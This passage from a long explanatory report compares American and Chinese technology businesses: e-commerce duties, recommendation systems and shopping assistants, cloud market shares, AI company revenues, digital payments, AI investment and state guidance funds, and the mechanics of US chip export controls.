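Importers pay ordinary duty on goods that arrive in bulk, which is 12% for most clothing. For a garment with a customs value below €25, that is less than the €3 flat charge. Shein says the saving outweighs the cost of its European warehouses. The system already covered more than 40% of its European deliveries in the third quarter, and Shein expects it to cover most of them in the second half of 2027. If the system works, the new duty will have affected where Shein stores its clothes more than where it sources them.

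TikTok Shop was less exposed in the United States because many of its merchants already kept stock there. Outside estimates put its American sales at about $9 billion in 2024 and more than $15 billion in 2025.

### Who owns TikTok in the United States

A joint venture majority-owned by American and other non-Chinese investors has run TikTok's American app since January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% limit in the law that forced the sale, and other investors hold the rest.

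TikTok's American joint venture controls American users' data, content moderation and the retraining of the recommendation system. But ByteDance's American subsidiaries kept e-commerce, advertising and marketing, so TikTok Shop is still a ByteDance business even though it operates inside an app that ByteDance no longer controls.

### How AI chooses what shoppers see

Recommendation systems are the oldest large-scale use of AI in e-commerce, and still the most important commercially. A platform with hundreds of millions of products cannot examine each one closely every time someone opens the app, so it narrows them down in stages. A fast model picks a few thousand that resemble what the shopper has viewed or bought. A slower model then estimates how likely the shopper is to click on each one and to buy it. Finally, the platform ranks them by combining those estimates with its fees and what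 merchants will pay for advertising.

Suppose one merchant offers $1 per click for an advertisement with a 2% chance of a click, and another offers 50 cents for one with a 6% chance. The platform earns an average of 2 cents each time it shows the first and 3 cents each time it shows the second, so the lower bidder wins. Better predictions raise revenue without adding customers or products, but running the prediction systems takes a lot of computing power.

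Amazon and Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, can learn a lot from what people search for. Douyin and TikTok rely more on how long someone watches a video, so they can suggest a product before the viewer has thought of buying it.

### Assistants that buy things

Shopping assistants replace some of the searching with a conversation, and some also place the order. Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao, Alipay and its travel and food-delivery services in January 2026. It reported more than 120 million orders in six days during a promotion the following month. The orders show that the system can handle high volume, but they are weak evidence that people prefer to shop this way, because Alibaba was giving away 25-yuan vouchers, enough for a free milk tea.

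Amazon said more than 300 million customers used its assistant, Rufus, in 2025, and credited it with almost $12 billion a year in extra sales. That would be less than 2% of the estimated value of goods sold on Amazon. Amazon's sales figure may be too high, since people who ask detailed questions about a product are often closer to buying it anyway. Another Amazon feature, Buy for Me, can order from other retailers' websites.

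In September 2025, OpenAI began letting Americans buy from some merchants inside ChatGPT, but in March 2026 it shifted towards sending them to the merchants' own checkouts. In January 2026, Google introduced a shared standard that lets its assistants complete purchases with participating retailers. Neither company has published a count of purchases to compare with Alibaba's.

Alibaba has an advantage in e-commerce because it owns the model, the marketplace and the payment service. OpenAI has a huge audience but has to win over merchants one by one. Amazon, which has the merchants, does not want other companies' assistants on its site, and in November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that shopped on Amazon for its users.

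However, Alibaba's advantage is largely limited to its own services. When ByteDance put its Doubao assistant in control of a phone in December 2025, WeChat, Taobao and Alipay all restricted it within days. A platform loses the chance to show customers advertisements when a rival's assistant does the shopping, and both Chinese and American platforms have resisted this.

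## Cloud computing, software and other high-tech services

The American lead over China is wider in high-tech services than in almost anything else the two countries sell. The United States produced 43% of the world's total in 2024, and China produced 11%. China is ahead in high-tech manufacturing.

### What counts as a high-tech service

The US National Science Foundation sorts industries by how much they spend on research and development relative to their output. It calls the top group knowledge- and technology-intensive. The services in this group are software publishing, information technology services and scientific research. It excludes banks, law firms and consultancies. The foundation measures value added, which is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other industries.

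The percentages and the bottom row of the table below come from the *Executive Summary* by NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistical centre. The other dollar amounts are calculated from them.

| 2024 | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | $3.7 trillion | $1.6 trillion (43%) | $0.4 trillion (11%) |
| Manufacturing | $8.0 trillion | $1.7 trillion (21%) | $2.5 trillion (31%) |
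| Both | $11.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion (28%) | $2.9 trillion (25%) |

In software publishing alone, the American share is 75%. These figures exclude software that companies write for themselves. When Huawei's engineers write code for a phone or a base station, its value is usually counted as manufacturing, so the table probably understates how much software China produces.

The WTO's *Digitally Delivered Services Trade Dataset* covers services delivered across borders over computer networks, such as cloud computing, streaming, online finance and remote professional advice. The United States exported $741 billion of these services in 2024, or 15% of the world total, according to Bursa's *Digital shipments account for more than two-thirds of global services exports*.

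China's exports of all services, including shipping and tourism, came to about $450 billion that year, based on the 5.1% share of an $8.8 trillion total given in USITC's *Section III*. Even if China had delivered all of them digitally, the total would have been only about 60% of the American figure.

US and Chinese export statistics leave out services that the two countries' companies sell through subsidiaries in Ireland. Ireland was the world's third-largest exporter of services in 2025, with $565 billion, according to UNCTAD's *International trade* (2026), partly because Google and Meta run their European businesses from Dublin. When a French shop buys advertising from Google's Irish company, the sale counts as an Irish export, although the parent company is Californian. TikTok and Temu also serve Europeans through Irish companies, so China's export figures omit some sales too, but the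 American amounts are much larger.

### How renting computers works

A cloud provider fills data centres with servers and uses software to divide each server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A customer can start one with a few clicks or a line of code and pays for the time it runs. A ticket seller can rent 100 machines for the two hours after a big concert goes on sale and five for the rest of the week.

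Cloud computing works as a business because customers are busy at different times. If a server costs $1 an hour to own, whether or not it is used, a company that keeps it busy 15% of the time pays $6.67 for each useful hour. A provider that pools thousands of customers and keeps the server busy 60% of the time pays $1.67. If the provider charges $3, the customer saves more than half and the provider still earns a large margin.

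Larger providers have even lower costs. If designing a chip costs $500 million, the design adds $5,000 to the cost of each chip for a provider that installs 100,000, but only $250 for one that installs two million.

Customers also become tied to their provider's software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell hundreds of tools for storing data, checking identities and managing programs. An application built on one company's database may need rewriting and retesting before it runs on another's, and the engineers have to learn the new system. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. A European Union law will ban switching charges from January 2027, but the work involved in switching is a larger burden than the charges.

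These defences protect a leader's existing customers better than its market share. Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its market share fell three percentage points because the market grew 55% and much of the new spending went to AI, where customers had less existing work to move. AI chips also run for much longer stretches than ordinary servers, so pooling customers saves less, and a newcomer that can get chips and electricity has a chance. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported that Anthropic and SpaceX had entered the top ten for the first time.

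### Cloud shares in the world and in China

The world market shares come from Synergy Research Group, which counts rented computing, the software platforms that run on it and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. This market was worth $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

| Share of world cloud market | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
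| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| Huawei | – | about 1% |
| Tencent | – | about 1% |

Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% to 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion) in the same quarter, 凤凰网 reported, but its share of the world market has stayed flat because the market grew about as fast.

The table assigns revenue to countries by head office. By location, the United States has 44% of the market, according to ServerNews (2026), or about $74 billion in the quarter. Chinese spending was $14.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025* forecast growth of 26% for 2026. At that rate, China's market would have been worth $17 billion to $18 billion by the third quarter, about one-fourth the size of the American market.

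The forecast now looks low. Alibaba had 36% of the Chinese market in the third quarter of 2025, and its revenue from outside customers grew 64% over the following year. If Alibaba earned nearly all of that revenue in China, it alone would have enlarged the market by about 23% (0.36 × 0.64), so the forecast leaves almost no growth for other companies.

Omdia put Huawei second in China with 16% and Tencent third with 9%. Huawei is stronger than its world share suggests because many Chinese banks and state companies want cloud systems that run on their own premises or combine their own machines with rented ones. IDC, a research firm, valued this hybrid market at 145 billion yuan ($20 billion) in 2025 and ranked Huawei first.

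No American company competes freely for cloud customers in China. Cloud providers there need a telecoms licence, which foreign companies have generally been unable to hold on their own. Amazon therefore works through two local companies, Sinnet and NWCD, and Microsoft works through 21Vianet. The local partner holds the licence and operates the service, while the American company supplies the technology. In 2024 Beijing began allowing full foreign ownership of data centres in a few pilot areas, but by then Chinese providers dominated the market.

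The leading provider of AI cloud services in China depends on whether the measure is sales or tokens processed. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy, valued the market for "full-stack" AI cloud services at 58.1 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than double a year earlier. It put Alibaba's share at 42%, over twice that of ByteDance's Volcano Engine in second place, according to 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). But ByteDance handled 49% of the tokens processed on public clouds in the first half of 2025, and Alibaba 27%, according to IDC. ByteDance can process more tokens and still earn less because Alibaba also rents out a lot of raw computing power.

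### What AI companies earn

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue, or run rate, usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. It exceeds actual revenue when a company is growing, and it is easy to inflate.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put it at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The two sources must have measured different things, perhaps signed contracts in one case and sales in the other. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, a pace of $40 billion a year, fits the lower figure better.

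Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). This brings the combined total to about $131 billion. Actual revenue is a safer basis than run rate for comparison with Chinese companies. Alibaba's third-quarter yuan figure is converted at 6.7 to the dollar.

| Company | Period | Revenue |
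|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion |
| Alibaba, AI-related products | Third quarter of 2026 | $2.7 billion |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | All of 2025 | about $100 million |
| MiniMax | All of 2025 | about $79 million |

Zhipu and MiniMax together had about as much revenue in all of 2025 as Anthropic had on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Both have been growing fast, but even a tenfold increase in 2026 would only equal about ten days of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. Moonshot, DeepSeek and ByteDance are private and do not publish comparable figures.

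程 (2026) reported in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that Alibaba's AI revenue has at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. Alibaba's AI business is the closest thing China has to a large AI business with published accounts, but its revenue is not a good comparison for OpenAI's because it includes income from renting computing power to other companies. A fair American equivalent would also include the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though this would count some money twice because Anthropic and OpenAI pay much of their revenue to those companies to rent computing power.

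Anthropic told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). OpenAI's adjusted losses, by contrast, widened even as its sales grew (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

### Why Chinese AI earns so little

AI is heavily used in China, which was processing 500 trillion tokens a day by June. At the $1.20 per million tokens that Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.5 in January, that volume would bring in $600 million a day, or about $220 billion a year. China's whole AI cloud market was worth less than $9 billion in the first half of the year. Most of the tokens must therefore have gone to free chatbots or companies' own products, or been sold for a small fraction of that price.

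Prices are low partly because of open weights. Any cloud company can offer a popular open model, so its developer cannot charge much more than the cost of running it. A price war pushed prices down further. After DeepSeek launched a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut some prices by as much as 97% within weeks, and its large rivals followed. These companies could afford the cuts because they make their money from other businesses.

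The best Chinese models are no longer so cheap, since Kimi K3 cost nearly as much per task as its American rival. If Chinese laboratories can charge American prices when their models are good enough, part of the revenue gap results from the capability gap.

Chinese companies have always spent little on business software, mainly because software that saves labour is worth less where labour is cheap. A program that saves an employee 100 hours a year is worth $5,000 to a firm that pays $50 an hour and $1,000 to one that pays $10. Piracy also led buyers to expect free software. BSA, a trade group of software sellers, estimated that 66% of the software installed on Chinese computers in 2017 was unlicensed, compared with 15% in the United States.

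Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent gave away office programs such as DingTalk, Feishu and WeCom to bring in customers for their other services. Large state companies pay for software, but they tend to want custom systems that the supplier cannot easily resell to others. An American company that already pays monthly for each employee's software can add an AI subscription to the bill, while a Chinese AI company often has to get customers used to paying for software first.

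Chinese providers are looking beyond their usual customers. *AI가 바꾼 中 클라우드 시장* (김, 2026) describes cloud companies courting individuals and one-person businesses as growth in their usual business market slowed. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025. Those foreign sales count as a Chinese success in AI services if companies are classified by head office, but they are little evidence of how the Chinese market is doing.

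### Digital payments

Unlike business software, electronic payments are used far more in China than in the United States. Shoppers scan a merchant's QR code, or show one on a phone, and Alipay or WeChat Pay transfers the money. According to the People's Bank of China, non-bank payment companies handled about 1.3 trillion online transactions in 2024, or more than two a day for every person in the country. Visa, the largest American card network, processed about 258 billion worldwide in its 2025 financial year. The Chinese count includes gifts between friends and transfers into savings, so it overstates China's lead in shopping payments, but China is still ahead.

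Barcode payments spread in China because they were cheap for merchants. A street vendor needs only a printed sheet of paper, and merchants typically pay 0.6% or less of each sale. American merchants pay roughly 2% on credit cards, and banks return part of that to cardholders as rewards. Americans had little reason to switch because their cards already worked well and earned them these rewards. Cards had never taken hold in China, which partly explains its lead in barcode payments.

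In cross-border payments, however, American networks lead Chinese ones. A card network needs both shops and cardholders, because each group makes the network more useful to the other. Visa and Mastercard spent decades building up both in some 200 countries. Alipay and China's own card network, UnionPay, also work in many of them, but mostly for Chinese travellers and customers of partner apps in Asia. China's limits on moving money out of the country also hold them back. Since 2023 foreign visitors to China have been able to link a Visa or Mastercard to Alipay or WeChat Pay for most everyday purchases, so a single payment can use both a Chinese app and an American network.

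The United States and China each lead in digital payments in different ways. China's lead gives its companies customers and data at home, while the American lead gives Washington and the card companies influence abroad. For example, when Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in March 2022, cards issued by Russian banks stopped working in most other countries.

### Rules that split the market

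China kept its payment market largely closed while its own companies grew. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2012 that China had discriminated against foreign card networks, but American Express did not win approval to process domestic payments until 2020, and Mastercard's joint venture followed in 2023.

China's rules on AI and data also make it harder for American companies to sell there. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must register it with the internet regulator and keep its answers within political limits. Companies must also pass a security review before sending certain data abroad, including personal information on more than a million people. An American provider could meet these rules only by building a separate Chinese service, and OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen not to sell in China.

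The United States has also restricted access to its market. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has banned or restricted deals that would give Chinese companies access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health records or precise locations. A hospital or bank would take a large legal risk by using a Chinese cloud, although the rule does not ban Chinese clouds outright.

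World market shares therefore combine two home markets, each mostly closed to the other country's providers, with a smaller contested market elsewhere. *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that Alibaba plans to open its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, and to expand in Malaysia, Germany, France and the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese analyst told the newspaper that providers had mainly served Chinese businesses abroad but were starting to compete for local ones. They will have to persuade European customers that their data is safe from the Chinese government, two years after the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of users' data to China.

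Citigroup estimated that Alibaba's planned data centres could support about $160 billion in cloud revenue from external customers by the 2033 financial year. Amazon's cloud business already has annualized sales of $184 billion.

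## Investment: private capital and state funds

The United States invested roughly six to nine times as much in AI as China did in 2025, counting venture capital, company budgets and state funds. The most quoted ratio, 23 to one, covers only private investment.

Money for AI comes from four sources. Venture investors buy stakes in young private companies. Large companies use profits or loans to pay for data centres and chips, and record this spending as capital expenditure (capex). Companies that list on a stock exchange sell new shares to the public. Governments give grants, sign contracts or buy stakes through funds. Adding these sources together can count the same dollar more than once. If OpenAI raises a dollar from investors and pays it to Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft spends it on chips, that dollar counts as both venture funding and capex.

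### Where the ratio of 23 comes from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The figures come from the data firm Quid, which adds up financing rounds for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

Private investment grew by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 32% in China. The ratio of American to Chinese investment was only about 12 to one the year before, and over the whole period since 2013 it is less than six to one. A few very large deals did much to widen the gap in 2025. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was more than three times China's total for the year. The United States had 1,953 newly funded companies and China had 161, a ratio of about 12 to one.

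Chinese AI also depends less on venture capital. DeepSeek hardly appears in counts of funding rounds because a hedge fund financed it. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance build models with money from shopping, games and advertising. The state telecoms operators build data centres from their own budgets. Stanford HAI warns that its figures leave out government-backed funds.

### Adding the missing money

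Adding these items to China's side alone would cut the ratio to about three, but American companies also spend their profits on data centres. The table adds the same kinds of spending for both countries.

| 2025, in billions of dollars | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 286 | 12 |
| Capex of the largest internet companies | about 410 | 48–63 |
| State telecoms operators' spending on computing | – | about 10 |
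| Government funds, contracts and grants | about 2 | 8–18 |
| Total | about 698 | 78–103 |

The company row compares Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Chinese figure is a range only because of ByteDance, which is private. ByteDance planned to spend more than $20 billion in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *张一鸣2800亿重仓* (2026). *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that $70 billion would be more than double ByteDance's 2025 spending, which gives an upper limit of $35 billion for that year.

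China's three telecoms operators planned combined capital spending of about 290 billion yuan for 2025. China Mobile assigned a quarter of its own capital spending to computing, and the figures in the table are based on the assumption that the other two did the same.

State funding is the least certain of the investment figures. Government funds invested an estimated $184 billion in Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, or $18 billion a year if they invested it all in the last ten years of that period. In the United States, Stanford HAI counted $20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, or less than $2 billion a year.

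The totals give a ratio of between about 7 and 9. Counting only capex and the telecoms operators, which avoids most of the double counting, lowers it to between 5.6 and 7. Both calculations include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and omit smaller builders such as Oracle and Baidu.

### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

The four American companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent together spent 131.9 billion yuan ($19.7 billion), according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026).

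| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | All of 2026 | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | a significant increase |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $170 billion | – |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | – |
| Tencent | $12.2 billion | – | near the 2026 peak |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | – | among its heaviest years |
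| ByteDance | – | $30–70 billion, from press reports | up to $100 billion, from press reports |

Fitzgerald thinks the four American companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Their guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion.

Tencent's capex was 6.3 times its level a year earlier and equalled 39% of its revenue. The company expects its cash payments to stay near their peak through 2027 and then probably fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

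Alibaba spent more in the June quarter than in the September one. AI spending raised its capital expenditure by 75% as quarterly profit fell 76%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). Alibaba attributed the increase to more expensive chip components as well as extra capacity, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

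ByteDance's reported capital spending budget for 2026 has kept growing. In May, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company would increase it to about 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), with a larger share for Chinese chips. By September, ByteDance was discussing up to $70 billion. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* put its net profit for the first half of the year at $20 billion. At that rate, a year's profit would cover little more than half of a $70 billion budget. Banks have been willing to lend the rest. ByteDance sought a $20 billion loan and raised $29.6 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026).

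Access to computing power, rather than money, may be what limits these companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November that changing rules on computing power might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for capacity and investment (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that all Chinese companies now had less advanced computing power available to build or rent, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). Chinese companies' budgets for 2027 are therefore weaker evidence of future computing power than those of American companies.

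### How a Chinese guidance fund works

A government guidance fund is a state-initiated investment fund that is supposed to earn a return and also steer money into industries the government favours. A typical city fund works like this:

1. The city puts in part of the money, often 20% to 30%. State banks, state-owned companies and private investors supply the rest.
2. The fund hires a professional manager, or divides its money among smaller funds that each have one.
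3. The manager proposes companies. City officials may sit on the investment committee or hold a veto, and many cities have required the manager to invest a minimum amount locally.
4. After several years the fund sells its stakes and divides the proceeds.

If a city puts 3 billion yuan into a 10-billion-yuan fund that then loses 2 billion, the city loses 600 million if the partners share losses in proportion to their stakes, or the full 2 billion if it promised to take the first loss to attract private money. Some funds instead shift the risk to founders, with contracts that require them to buy back the fund's shares if the company misses its targets. Officials like these clauses because an investigator might treat a bad investment as a loss of state assets.

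China's State Council tried to change these incentives in January 2025. It told local governments not to set up funds just to lure companies from elsewhere, encouraged them to relax requirements that funds invest locally, and said evaluators should not judge a fund on one failed project or one bad year.

The announced size of a guidance fund is a target, and funds often raise less. Luong, Arnold and Murphy found in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021) that by early 2020 such funds had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan but had raised only 4.76 trillion.

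### The national chip and AI funds

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. Its backers include the finance ministry and state banks. It raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The three rounds total about $100 billion, roughly half of what the four American companies spent in the third quarter of 2026.

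China set up a separate national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. The third Big Fund is one of its main investors, so adding the two together counts some money twice.

In March 2025 Beijing announced a venture fund that news reports valued at 1 trillion yuan, or $138 billion. Beijing hopes to raise that total over the fund's 20-year life, mostly from local governments and private investors. Spread evenly, it would be about $7 billion a year for all advanced technologies, including AI.

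### The listings of 2026

Four Chinese AI companies listed in Hong Kong in the first nine days of 2026.

| Company | Business | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| Biren | AI chips | about $720 million |
| MiniMax | AI models | about $620 million |
| Zhipu AI | AI models | about $560 million |
| Iluvatar CoreX | AI chips | about $470 million |

They raised less than $2.4 billion in total, about 6% of OpenAI's 2025 round. The later benefits of listing matter more. Early investors can sell their stakes and put the money into new companies, and a listed firm can issue more shares when its price is high. According to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), Zhipu was raising $5 billion from shares and convertible bonds by September. That was about nine times what it had raised in January. Alibaba, which listed years ago, sold HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares in August to pay for AI.

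Mainland investors have been at least as keen. Shares in Moore Threads, which designs AI chips, rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in Shanghai in December 2025. The jump helped existing shareholders, but it also meant the company had sold its new shares for a fraction of what buyers would have paid.

### Is the state money well spent?

The best evidence for state investment comes from a comparison of government and private venture funds by Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) finds that government funds chose AI firms that looked weaker beforehand but went on to grow faster than the firms private funds chose. Private investors also tended to follow the government's lead. These findings fit the usual argument for state investment, that officials can back useful companies that private investors overlook, often because the companies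 are far from Beijing or Shanghai. But the faster growth may partly come from government contracts and other help that came with the money.

CXMT is the most persuasive single case for state funding. The city of Hefei supplied most of its starting capital in 2016, when few private investors would have funded a new competitor to Samsung and SK Hynix. CXMT is now China's largest memory chip maker.

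The failures of state funding are just as large. Hongxin Semiconductor, in Wuhan, promised a 128-billion-yuan chip factory and won local government backing, then collapsed without producing a commercial chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. Anti-corruption investigators detained several of the Big Fund's managers in 2022. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle, much of it in data centres that local governments had encouraged in places with little demand.

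Failed investments alone do not show that state funding works badly, since private venture funds also lose money on most of their investments. The idle data centres are stronger evidence against it. Many cities made the same mistake at once because their officials favoured what they could count. State money seems to have worked best when it financed something China could not buy abroad, and worst when every province built its own version of the same thing. If so, the Big Fund can be worthwhile despite poor financial returns, because its purpose is to keep Chinese chipmaking going if foreign supplies stop.

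### The American risk

American AI investment depends on revenue that has not yet arrived. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald reports that this was 70% less than a year earlier, and that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter.

Google says that servers and networking equipment account for about 65% of its infrastructure spending and last six years, while data centres last seven to 40. If the same mix applied to all four companies, and buildings lasted 20 years, then $730 billion of spending in 2026 would add this much to costs every year:

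(0.65 × 730) / 6 + (0.35 × 730) / 20 ≈ $92 billion

That figure covers a single year's investment and excludes electricity, staff and interest. If better chips made the servers obsolete after three years instead of six, the cost would rise to about $171 billion.

Some obligations do not show up in capex but still fall due if AI revenue is lower than expected. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Meta is paying 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029.

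The companies have reasons to be confident. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says it can fund the plan. But the investments are linked, so a weak year at OpenAI or Anthropic would also hurt the cloud companies that rent them chips and the lenders that finance the data centres. The United States would keep its present lead in computing power after a crash because the chips would still exist, but companies would buy fewer chips afterwards.

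China's large companies run a similar risk on a smaller scale. Tencent and Alibaba together had a free cash outflow of 103.6 billion yuan ($15 billion) in the September quarter, though Tencent's free cash flow would have been positive without prepayments for computing power. The Chinese state is more exposed than the American one because local governments own some of the investments that might fail.

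### Limits on investing across the border

A US Treasury rule in force since January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. For AI, the restrictions depend largely on how much computation was used to train the company's model.

| Training computation | Treatment of an American investment |
|---|---|
| Over 10^25 operations | Banned |
| Over 10^23 operations | The investor must notify the Treasury |

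Lower thresholds apply to some biological models, and the rule bans investment in AI of any size for military or mass-surveillance use. DeepSeek V4 Pro's main training run used slightly less computation than the general threshold for a ban, so whether an American fund could buy a stake in its developer might depend on how much computation later training stages added.

The rule also exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so an American fund that could not join a private round at a Chinese AI company may be able to buy the company's shares once they trade in Hong Kong. A December 2025 law codified the restrictions, extended them to more technologies, and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write the new rules.

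China also limits cross-border investment. It restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so investors in companies such as Alibaba usually own shares in an offshore firm that has contracts with the Chinese business but does not own all of it. Chinese companies must also register foreign listings with the securities regulator. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Founders can therefore no longer assume that moving a company abroad will allow them to sell it to an American buyer.

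### What a dollar buys in each country

A dollar buys between 40% and 64% as much AI computing power in China as it does at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in the United States. Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) in China, 虎嗅网 reports, compared with about $38 billion at Colossus 2. But Huawei's chips need more power for the same work. Assuming the same power use as Huawei's Horinger site, the broker's estimate comes to about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2 and $79,000 at Horinger itself. Newer Huawei chips may narrow the gap.

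Cheap construction does not make up the difference. If buildings are 35% of the cost, as at Google, halving their price saves only 17.5% of the total. State money has a further disadvantage because Beijing told state-funded data centres in 2025 to use only Chinese chips, according to Reuters.

郑 reports that Lau expects equipment to be much cheaper in 2028 than in 2026 and 2027, so companies in both countries are buying when prices are high.

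Money spent in China goes furthest on labour. Average pay in China's software and information technology sector was about 239,000 yuan ($33,000) in 2024, while the median American software developer earned about $133,000. The same salary budget therefore pays for roughly four times as many people in China, although the gap is smaller for the few researchers whom laboratories in both countries want. A company that mainly needs engineers to integrate an existing model into a factory or hospital gets more for its money in China. Frontier laboratories get more in the United States because they spend most of their money on computing.

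## Export controls: what the rules forbid and where they leak

American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the newest AI chips, the best chipmaking machines and the memory that AI chips need. Since 19 November 2026 they have also restricted large-scale renting of chips in other countries. BIS has approved sales of 879,000 somewhat older chips to China, but few had arrived by mid-July.

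Exports that require a licence may still be allowed, depending on how BIS has announced it will treat that kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses almost all applications, while under case-by-case review it judges each sale separately.

### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so many of them could reach China without entering the United States. The United States claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a foreign-made product if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose main equipment does.

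Suppose a start-up in Shanghai designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC. No American company takes part in the sale, but TSMC still has to ask three questions:

1. Does making the chip depend on American technology? Practically every advanced chip factory uses equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, all American companies, so the answer is yes.
2. Is the chip powerful enough to be on the American control list?
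3. Does the list require a licence for this destination or this customer?

If all three answers are yes, TSMC needs the US government's permission to ship the chip from Taiwan to Shanghai. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, extended this authority to chips going anywhere in the world. BIS has since scrapped most of that rule but kept its worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

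TSMC complies because the United States could cut it off from tools, spare parts and design software. In 2020 Washington applied a version of the rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main test of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations, but the bit length is half, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers.

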